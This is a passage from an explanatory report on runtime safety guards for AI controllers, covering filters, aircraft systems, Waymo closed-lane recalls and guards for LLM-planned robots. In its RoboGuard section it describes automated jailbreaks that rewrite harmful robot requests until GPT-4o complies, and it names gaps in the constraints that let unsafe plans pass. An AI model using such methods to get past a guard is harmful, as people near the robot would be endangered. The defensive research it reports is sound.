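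If the allowance is too large, the filter can have no acceptable command left. *CoCoNav* (2026), which describes a robot that moves through crowds, notes this problem for planners that treat uncertain predictions as strict limits. Its robot checks a normal plan and a contingency plan, and brakes if neither passes. Braking is a reasonable last resort for a slow robot on a floor.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs another safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of circling in clear airspace, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Circling requires clear airspace and enough fuel to continue until someone can help. Two hazards can also require different escapes. If a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a guard that handles the most urgent danger first may make it pull up and cross the boundary. A guard that handles both dangers together can search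 for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop.

Even a filter that predicts accurately can leave many runs unsafe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looked ahead with an exact copy of the simulator in which learned controllers were operating robots, which is the best model a filter could have. The filter raised the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of controller and task set, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one combination, the share rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of runs remained unsafe. Outside a simulator, the filter must also measure the obstacle's position correctly.

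### Software that overrides a fighter pilot

Some of the best evidence that this approach can work on a real machine comes from the F-16 fighter, where the unverified controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

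In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun using the system on these aircraft less than two years earlier.

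The pilot was unconscious, the aircraft was diving, and the instructor's warnings had not helped. The rescue is therefore unusually clear evidence that the guard caught a hazard, though one rescue cannot show how often the system works.

The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The system therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be dangerous. It also stays off if a component it relies on has failed, because with bad navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off. Each of these exceptions leaves the aircraft unprotected in some situations.

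The designers chose this order because pilots would not otherwise have used the system. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary recovery. To find out when a recovery counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to recover. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

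Auto GCAS thus lets the aircraft come very close to the edge of the recoverable set, which leaves little room for errors in its model. It can do this partly because it uses one fixed manoeuvre that engineers could verify in advance and that pilots already knew from their training. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. That reliability would be far too low if the software were the only thing keeping an aircraft safe, but Auto GCAS is normally a backup for a pilot who is also trying to avoid the ground.

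### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems that used neural networks as the AI controllers. Each system ran on a single computer, with the network in one isolated section and the guard and fallback in another. This separation is meant to keep a crash or cyberattack in the network's section from spreading to the guard and fallback.

Their first machine was a pendulum that stands upright at the end of a rotating arm and falls over unless a motor keeps adjusting it. The fallback was a simple conventional controller. The researchers calculated the region of states from which it could bring the pendulum back to balance, and scored how far the current state was from the centre of that region, from 0 when the pendulum is balanced to 1 at the region's edge. The guard switched to the fallback when the score reached 1, and gave control back to the network only when it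 fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose balance under the network's control. The guard switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network took over again.

The guard also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. The controller had to finish each cycle within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measurements was 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds under the limit.

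Unlike the guard in the Simplex argument, the guard in this experiment checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, so a bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum beyond recovery before the guard detected the problem. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction. They omitted it because the computer had little time to spare and the calculated region was smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated the pendulum from points around the edge of the region, varying the model's figures by 5%, and found none from which the fallback failed. This is good evidence for that pendulum, but not a proof.

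The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through laboratory corridors. The guard measured distances with lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses, and did not use the camera. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor and made braking hard to calculate.

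They tested these limits in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. It slowed in stages and stopped without hitting it.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The guard ordered a stop within one lidar cycle, a tenth of a second.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, and the guard repeatedly slowed it down, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

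The tests show that the design can work on real hardware and that the guard can contain a controller that has gone wrong. They cannot show how often it would fail, because the researchers describe individual runs in one building. The protection was also weaker at the sides than at the front, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger side margins would have caused many unnecessary stops. The researchers considered the smaller margins sufficient because the network normally drove at no more than 1 metre per second.

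### Filters that learn what is recoverable

Many machines are too complex for engineers to calculate the recoverable states, especially when the input is a camera image, so researchers train neural networks to estimate them. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng (2026) learned such estimates for problems with up to 80 quantities in the state, far more than a grid can handle. Feng also used a learned filter to stop a small physical car from colliding. But a learned estimate can be wrong in either direction. Jang and Xiao warn that, with unusual arrangements of obstacles, a network can classify a dangerous state as safe without warning, and they train theirs to err on the side of caution.

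Another response is to measure the network's errors and put a statistical limit on them, commonly with conformal prediction. Engineers record how wrong the network was in past cases, choose a margin that would have covered, say, 80% of those errors, and apply it to new predictions. The 80% coverage holds only if the new cases come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. A moving machine breaks that condition because each state depends on the one before.

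*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes ACoFi, a filter that adjusts the margin as the machine moves. ACoFi predicts a safety score for each proposed action. After the action, it uses the next camera image to calculate what the score should have been. It increases the margin if its predictions have been too high and reduces it if they have been accurate. When the score minus the margin is too low, the filter switches to a learned fallback.

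They tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering varied in ways the network had not seen in training. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, the car with no filter spent an average of 17.8 steps per run in states counted as unsafe, compared with 3.4 with a fixed margin and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder simulation with 1,000 steps per run, the averages were 287 with no filter, 140 with a fixed margin and 20 with the most cautious version of ACoFi. In this second test, the filters also cut the number of goals the car reached per run from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed margin and 0.8 with that version of ACoFi.

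These figures look better than they are, because the researchers counted a state as unsafe when the network's own score was too low, not when there was a collision. The guarantee also relies on that score. It limits the long-run share of steps on which the score turns out worse than the filter allowed for, and the limit in the first simulation was 20%. That would permit more than 100 such errors in a 600-step run, and several could fall in the second before a crash. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result a "soft safety guarantee". They also do not certify that the fallback is safe, only that the network expects it to be safer than carrying on.

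*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies a car and a pedestrian, where the filter must also infer what the pedestrian will do. The usual conformal method counts a wrong inference as a failure of the filter and makes the filter more cautious. The researchers separated inference errors from filter failures, which let them certify a less restrictive filter that rejected fewer commands in simulation. The certificate is still statistical, so it gives little assurance about pedestrians who behave differently from the simulated ones.

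Other papers identify further gaps in such guarantees. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a limit on missed hazards protects the machine only if the fallback works whenever the filter refuses a command. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that a limit for each step does not directly give the same limit for a whole journey, because errors add up and may be related. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that retries raise the risk. If a filter wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous commands and the AI controller can submit ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through can rise to nearly 10%.

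For these reasons, *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that developers not use the same word, "safe", for a mathematical proof, a guarantee that holds for limited disturbances, and a good result in tests. Some learned filters come with a proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a network to identify recoverable states, then formally verifies that the fallback keeps the machine in those states. But the verification uses another neural network's approximation of how the machine moves, so a filter proved safe on a model of a dry road could still brake too late on a wet road.

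## What if the guard misreads the world?

A safety filter can fail because its model of the machine is inaccurate, for example about how well the brakes work on a wet road. It can also fail because its information about the surroundings is wrong. In road vehicles, that information usually comes from a perception system, the software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a world model.

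In the vehicle example, the barrier filter requires braking at 1 metre per second squared when the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and an obstacle is 50 metres ahead. If the perception system wrongly places that obstacle 80 metres ahead, the same formula lets the vehicle accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared. If the perception system misses the obstacle entirely, the filter sets no limit. The calculation is correct each time, but as Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

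### Guards that need no AI to see

Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the guard senses its surroundings and acts without AI, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The drone that must stay inside a block of airspace is in this class because its guard needs only ordinary instruments and stored data.

In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard itself depends on AI, usually for perception. A self-driving car's guard has to know where other road users are, what the signs and markings mean, and how the road is laid out. To verify that information conventionally, engineers would specify what the world model must contain and how accurate it must be, list the errors that could cause harm, and show that the software avoids them. Developers of learned perception typically have none of this. They use learning because nobody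 can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and every light.

Many researchers have tried to make perception robust, so that a small change in an image does not change how a network interprets it. Without robustness, a few small stickers can make a network misread a traffic sign. But a robust network can still be inaccurate, for example if it consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observed that robustness is the wrong target because a guard needs accurate perception. They also pointed out that methods that guarantee robustness had worked only on fairly simple systems.

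The drone's guard has an easier job partly because it covers only one hazard, leaving the boundary. It would not prevent a collision with a second drone inside the same airspace. The arrangement is safe only if someone makes sure that staying inside the boundary is enough, for example by keeping other aircraft out.

### Where the guard gets its picture of the road

Suppose a car's main perception system misses a pedestrian in dark clothes crossing ahead, and the AI controller proposes to keep going at speed. Whether a guard stops the car depends on where the guard gets its world model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, which reduce to four basic designs.

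| Source of the guard's information | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller's own world model | Dangerous manoeuvres near objects in the model | Any hazard missing from the model |
| A separate perception system and world model | Some hazards that the AI controller's perception missed | Hazards that the guard's perception misses |
| One world model built from several perception systems | Errors by one system that the others correct | Errors the systems share, and mistakes in combining them |
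| Simple sensors and conventional software, as a backup behind the rest | Hazards those sensors can detect, even if all the AI perception fails | Hazards it cannot sense, has no rule for or detects too late |

If the guard shares the AI controller's world model and that model misses a pedestrian, the guard calculates for an empty road and approves the command. The guard is still useful if the controller steers towards a pedestrian who is in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise two published designs for checking actions while relying on the same world model as the system they check. The AI Safety Force Field is meant to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law.

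A guard with its own perception might detect the pedestrian and brake. Its world model can also be simpler, because the AI controller must distinguish a cyclist from a parked van to predict where each will go, while a guard could draw a generous box around every object. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby rate this design no higher than a shared model, because the guard's model may be the flawed one and its perception is no easier to verify. Their rating concerns what engineers can prove, and a second perception system would presumably still prevent some collisions. It would also add false interventions, because the car would brake whenever the guard wrongly detected an obstacle.

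Combining several perception systems into one world model lets radar correct a camera's mistake, but Bloomfield and Rushby call the result "weakly assured". The combining step can fail, as it did before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the software kept reclassifying what it had detected. The systems can also fail together on a scene that is hard for all of them. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise self-driving car and was dragged several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data included such a scene. Engineers therefore cannot assume that two systems fail independently and multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

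Bloomfield and Rushby are most hopeful about a way of combining sensors that resembles a theory of human perception. The software uses its world model to predict the next sensor readings and looks for an explanation when the error is large. If a car it has been following suddenly disappears, the software can infer that an undetected vehicle may be blocking the view, add that vehicle to the model and change lane as a precaution.

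A recent collision shows why a system should remember what has gone out of view. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a driverless Waymo taxi followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo has since updated its fleet's software.

Checking predictions against sensor data does not catch a consistent blind spot. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds. Its model of the world omits the truck, so its predicted image does too, and the sensor data match the prediction until the car hits the truck.

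### Crude guards and refined guards

A conventional backup, perhaps consisting of a forward-looking radar, a short program and the brakes, could stop the vehicle for a pedestrian whom all the AI perception had missed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this backup the only part of the design that can support a strong safety claim.

A simple guard tends to act late and hard. A guard that detects a stationary obstacle 80 metres ahead can stop a car from 20 metres per second by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely mind. If the guard cannot confirm the obstacle until it is 35 metres away, it has to brake at 5.7, close to the car's limit of 6. If it cannot confirm the obstacle until 30 metres, the car cannot stop in time.

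A simple guard also misses many kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and a forward collision is only one kind. When the American Automobile Association tested the automatic emergency brakes sold in ordinary cars, they were somewhat effective at preventing a car from hitting the one in front, but did nothing to prevent collisions with cars crossing at a junction.

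Bloomfield and Rushby also give a reasonable counterargument. Accidents develop in many different ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A few simple guards might therefore cover many accidents, if engineers could show that the guards always triggered the right response.

Engineers thus have a choice between crude guards they can verify, whose interventions passengers may not tolerate, and refined guards that passengers would accept but engineers cannot verify. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for everyday running, a limitation system that steps in when the plant nears the edge of its normal range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system must meet the full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

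A car's AI controller might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A conventional backup, which cannot recognise a box, would brake hard at the last moment. An AI-based guard between the two would also fail to identify the object, but would detect it early enough to change lanes.

This division of labour makes the AI-based guard's task much easier to test. Engineers can check whether it keeps emergency stops down to, say, one in a thousand hours, but they cannot drive for a billion hours to show that it never misses a deadly hazard. The strong safety claim then depends on the backup alone, so it covers only hazards the backup can sense and respond to, which would not include a red light if the backup is a radar that triggers the brakes.

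### A backup for each driving situation

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making the backup less crude by building several versions, each for a narrow driving situation. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, so these narrow situations are called micro-ODDs.

One backup struggles to cover everything because stopping distances vary so much. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second in dense traffic, but 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second on a freeway. At a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, the freeway stop takes 225 metres. A guard that reacted to everything within 75 metres would make a car in traffic brake constantly, while one that checked only 10 metres ahead would react too late to stop the car on a freeway.

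Bloomfield and Rushby propose radar and emergency braking as the backup in traffic. On the freeway, the backup would use cameras that look further ahead, conventional image processing and control of the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current situation and select the matching backup. Engineers would have to verify the detector too, but its task is much simpler than recognising every object on the road, and it might not need AI.

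They do not report a test of this design, and it is weakest when the situation changes. If a car on an open freeway comes up to a queue and the detector selects the traffic backup while the car is still doing 30 metres per second, the backup will not look nearly far enough ahead. Engineers could prevent that mistake by tying the choice to the speedometer, but other changes, such as the start of roadworks, do not show up on any simple instrument.

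### The 737 MAX: conventional software and one bad sensor

A guard without AI can still act on wrong information. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, conventional flight software acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward, so they tend to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, so that the aircraft would handle as certification rules require when it approaches a stall. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could act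 again five seconds later, and could keep doing so while the reading stayed high.

The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. In October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The pilots countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Other causes included Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond and the way regulators had certified the aircraft, both of which investigators criticised.

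MCAS was not strictly a guard, because it issued its own commands and did not check anyone else's. But it could override the pilots, as a guard can override an AI controller. The fatal error was that it intervened when it should not have, even though it responded to the reading it received as its designers had specified.

The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after requiring Boeing to change the software. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On Flight 302 they differed by about 60 degrees. Even when the sensors agree, MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column. These limits still protect the aircraft if both sensors are wrong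 in the same way.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. MCAS can switch off when its sensors disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A guard on an AI controller can't do the same, because that would leave an untrusted controller in charge. If a self-driving car's camera and radar disagree about an obstacle, the car has to slow down or stop, so some of these interventions will be false alarms.

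A third source of information allows a majority vote, and a US law of December 2022 requires the MAX to have a third source calculated from other measurements. Voting can still fail when two sensors are wrong in the same way. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France, killing seven people. French investigators found that water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and held them at almost the same angle. As a result, the aircraft's stall protection did not work when the crew slowed down at low altitude to test it.

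### Margins for perception error

If engineers know how wrong a measurement can be, they can build the error into the guard. Let D be the measured distance to the obstacle and e the largest amount by which it might be too long. The barrier function for the vehicle becomes

h = D − e − v²/(2b)

If an obstacle's measured distance is 50 metres and the measurement could be off by 5 metres, h falls from 16.7 to 11.7 metres. The filter then requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 1. The vehicle is safe for any error up to 5 metres, but it brakes harder than necessary when the measurement is right.

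Such a margin doesn't help if the perception system misses the pedestrian altogether, because D is then the distance to something farther away. The warehouse guard avoided this problem by counting only floor that its sensors had confirmed as clear and treating space with no reading as blocked. This approach slows movement, and it still fails if a sensor reports, for instance, a sheet of glass as clear space.

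In recent experiments, the ACoFi filter dealt with part of the problem by widening its margin when its predictions turned out too optimistic. But it checks each prediction against the next camera image. If the network misses an obstacle in two consecutive images, the prediction matches the new reading and the margin stays the same, just as with the white truck.

Nesti and colleagues, whose rover's guard relied on lidar instead of the camera, also discuss checking the neural network directly. A guard could estimate how uncertain the network is, detect inputs unlike its training data, or look for images that an attacker has altered. They leave all three to future work, so the rover's successful stops support using a separate sensor but do not show that a guard can tell when perception has failed.

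### A closed lane with nothing in it

A collision check would not be sufficient even with perfect information about obstacles. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

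The department's spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

A manoeuvre can pass a collision check and still be dangerous. At 25 metres per second, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 52 metres to stop, so driving into a closed lane that is clear for 200 metres easily passes the check. But a worker may step out from behind a truck, in a place where nobody expects traffic. To prevent that danger, the guard has to detect from cones and signs that the lane is closed.

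*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, covers similar events from earlier in the year. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones marking a closure. Waymo attributes the May events to the software "failing to recognize the construction zone", giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. So some of the cars may have entered a dangerous area because they were avoiding something else, and a stricter collision check could make that kind of error more likely.

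In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. The update also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, a sensible way to allow for uncertain perception. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's next recall listed eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The update clearly did not eliminate such errors, but we cannot tell whether it reduced their rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

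Other Waymo recalls involve hazards that a check for obstacles could also miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, which endangers any child who has not yet come into view. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

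Crash statistics can also miss these hazards, because they don't count a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is substantial evidence about crashes, but Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant software changes make firm conclusions difficult.

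If road authorities publish planned closures, a conventional guard can treat them as exclusion zones and check the car's position against them, without having to recognise a cone. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned closures. The published list won't include a lane that a crew closes without notice or a traffic break that police start on the spot.

By late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem and had barred its driverless cars from freeways in the meantime. This ban resembles the guard that keeps a drone inside its airspace, because ordinary navigation can detect when a car is about to join a freeway. It keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes, but it also blocks all the freeway trips that would have been safe.

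## Can conventional checks guard a robot that plans in ordinary language?

Engineers can program a conventional guard to treat a closed freeway lane as a region the car must not enter, but they have no fixed formula for "do not hurt anyone". Driving two metres forward is harmless in an empty room, but elsewhere it could make a robot hit someone lying on the floor or block a fire exit.

The problem is most pressing for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes a request such as "find my lost computer" and writes a plan using a few standard actions, like going to a region or inspecting an object. Other software then carries out each action. Because people can ask for anything, engineers cannot list every dangerous plan in advance. A second language model could check each plan, but it might also make mistakes, and a request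 that misled the first model might mislead the second.

### From a general rule to specific ones

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which combines a language model with conventional software. The language model translates general rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings, and the conventional software then checks the robot's plan against them.

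The robot's designers first give RoboGuard a few rules in plain English and a description of the actions the robot can take. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot runs, it sends RoboGuard a map of the regions it can drive to, the objects and people it has detected, and how they are all connected.

The language model takes the rules one at a time, reasons step by step about the map, and writes specific constraints. In one published example, the map included three people, a construction area, a knife, a hammer and a drill. The model turned "do not harm anyone" into bans on entering the two regions where people were standing and on inspecting the three tools. It also wrote a constraint against blocking a doorway. It turned the privacy rule into a ban on inspecting any of the people.

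The guard's model never receives the user's request, so someone who tricks the planner into writing a dangerous plan has no direct way to trick the guard's model into dropping a constraint.

### Checking a plan step by step

The model writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It uses the ordinary logical symbols for "not" (!) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time:

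- G p means that p is true at every step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true.

Suppose a robot's map shows a hallway, a doorway, an office with a desk, and a kitchen with a person in it. The language model might write two constraints:

G(!goto(kitchen))

G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway)))

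The first forbids going to the kitchen at any step. The second is meant to stop the robot from blocking the doorway. Whenever the robot goes there, it must later take some action other than going there.

The checking software combines the constraints and converts them into an automaton, a simple program that keeps one status and updates it after each action. Here the status can be "clear", "must leave the doorway" or "broken", and a plan passes only if it ends on "clear". Suppose the planner proposes four actions:

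| Step | Action | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(doorway) | Must leave the doorway |
| 2 | goto(office) | Clear |
| 3 | inspect(desk) | Clear |
| 4 | goto(doorway) | Must leave the doorway |

The plan fails because it ends with the robot in the doorway. Adding a fifth action, goto(hallway), would make it pass. If any action were goto(kitchen), the status would change to "broken" and stay that way whatever the robot did next.

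When a plan fails the safety check, RoboGuard is supposed to replace it with a safe plan as close as possible to the original. But the algorithm in the paper returns the original plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the constraints, so another step still has to find actions that satisfy them.

This checking stage is deterministic, while the stage that writes the constraints is learned.

### Testing RoboGuard against harmful requests

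The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven harmful behaviours:

- setting off a bomb near people
- blocking an emergency exit
- finding a weapon
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a dangerous area
- secretly watching a person
- driving into a person.

They wrote ten versions of each request, which made 70 prompts, and adapted some for outdoor settings. They ran every prompt on three simulated maps (a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area), for 210 trials per attack method.

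The planner used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused nearly all the harmful requests when the researchers made them openly, so only 1.3% succeeded even without RoboGuard. The researchers then used an automated method that rewrites a request until the planner complies. With these disguised requests, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The best-informed attacker, which could see the map and the guard's internal workings, succeeded in 5.2% of trials. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without the guard.

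The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot with 35 harmful prompts. The disguised requests succeeded every time without the guard and never with it. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result than in simulation to the simulated scenes being harder, but chance could also explain it. A guard that failed in 2.3% of independent trials would have a 44% chance of no failures in 35.

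The result on safe tasks is weaker than it looks because the main tests used tasks such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a place to sit, none of which required the robot to approach anyone. In the published example, "do not harm anyone" became a ban on entering any region with a person in it, which would prevent a delivery robot from handing anyone a parcel.

The guard also relied heavily on the language model's step-by-step reasoning. On maps of an office building, the attack succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned first and in 12.8% when it had to write the constraints immediately. Without the reasoning, it left out some constraints and got others wrong. When the researchers made the model's choice of words more random, the success rate rose to 25.7% without reasoning but stayed at 4.3% with it. The checking software was the same throughout, so these differences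 all came from the learned stage.

### What the proof covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's second stage always produces a result that satisfies the constraints a language model wrote in the first stage, whatever plan it receives. The theorem defines "safe" as satisfying those constraints, so if the model writes none about a hammer, a plan to fetch the hammer for an attack can pass without contradicting the proof. The failures in the tests came from missing or unsuitable constraints, and some of the trials depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

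A constraint can also be weaker than the model's explanation of it. In the published example, the explanation said that the robot must leave the doorway "immediately", but the formula used F, which sets no deadline. The researchers' instructions to the model had suggested this formula. Replacing F with X would require the very next action to be something other than going to the doorway. Even then, the robot might not move, because its next action could be to inspect an object beside the door.

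The bans on entering a region have a similar gap, because the planner's "inspect" action also drives the robot to the object. A constraint that forbids only goto(kitchen) would therefore allow inspect(kettle), which takes the robot to the same person. To close the gap, another constraint or the software that translates the plan would have to account for that movement.

The constraints also depend on the map. In one test, the researchers told the real robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected someone, the guard added a constraint and blocked the collision. If the robot had not detected the person, the guard would have had no basis for that constraint.

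RoboGuard also checks the plan, not the motion that carries it out. A robot could follow an approved route and still brake too late to avoid hitting someone who steps in front of it. The researchers acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on how the machine moves. A robot with this kind of guard therefore still needs a safety filter for its motor commands.

### Dangerous requests with no bad intent

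RoboGuard did much worse in a later test by the developers of a competing guard. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-4o on their own set of 230 commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous. RoboGuard authorised 39 of the unsafe commands and blocked 21 of the safe ones. In a household simulator, it authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks.

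Many of these hazards did not involve an obviously harmful request. Some came from missing information, such as when someone asks the robot to take a bottle to a person in the bedroom without saying what is in it. Others appeared only after the robot had finished, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The researchers had an interest in the outcome and designed the test themselves, so RoboGuard might do better on an independent test. But the results are good evidence that a low failure rate against malicious requests does not carry over to other hazards.

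Their own guard, SafeGate, also combines a language model with fixed rules. The language model looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in what is known about the person. It considers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities and dangerous after-effects. It then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that specifies how to prevent it. The final decision is deterministic:

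- If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, SafeGate rejects the command.
- If important information is missing or no template fits, it asks the user.
- Otherwise, it authorises the command and attaches conditions for other software to check as the robot works.

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The researchers also gave the commands directly to two language models, which could likewise authorise, reject or ask. GPT-4o and Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Flash authorised no unsafe commands either, but only 43 and 10 of the safe ones. A guard can easily avoid missing hazards by blocking most requests, so authorising no unsafe commands means little unless it also lets safe ones through.

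SafeGate does poorly on ambiguous commands. It asked for clarification on only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone.

Both tests of RoboGuard used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they do not show how well a current model would write the constraints. A newer model might recognise more hazards, but an attacker could use a newer model too. A guard for a general-purpose robot also has to recognise hazards in every task the robot might do. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this an open challenge and suggests such guards may need to be "safety generalists" themselves.

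### Learning rules from past mistakes

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, start from what went wrong in earlier runs instead of from general rules. One language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, studies the record of a completed run and writes new constraints in temporal logic. In the video game Minecraft, for example, it might write:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X(!craft_wooden_pickaxe))

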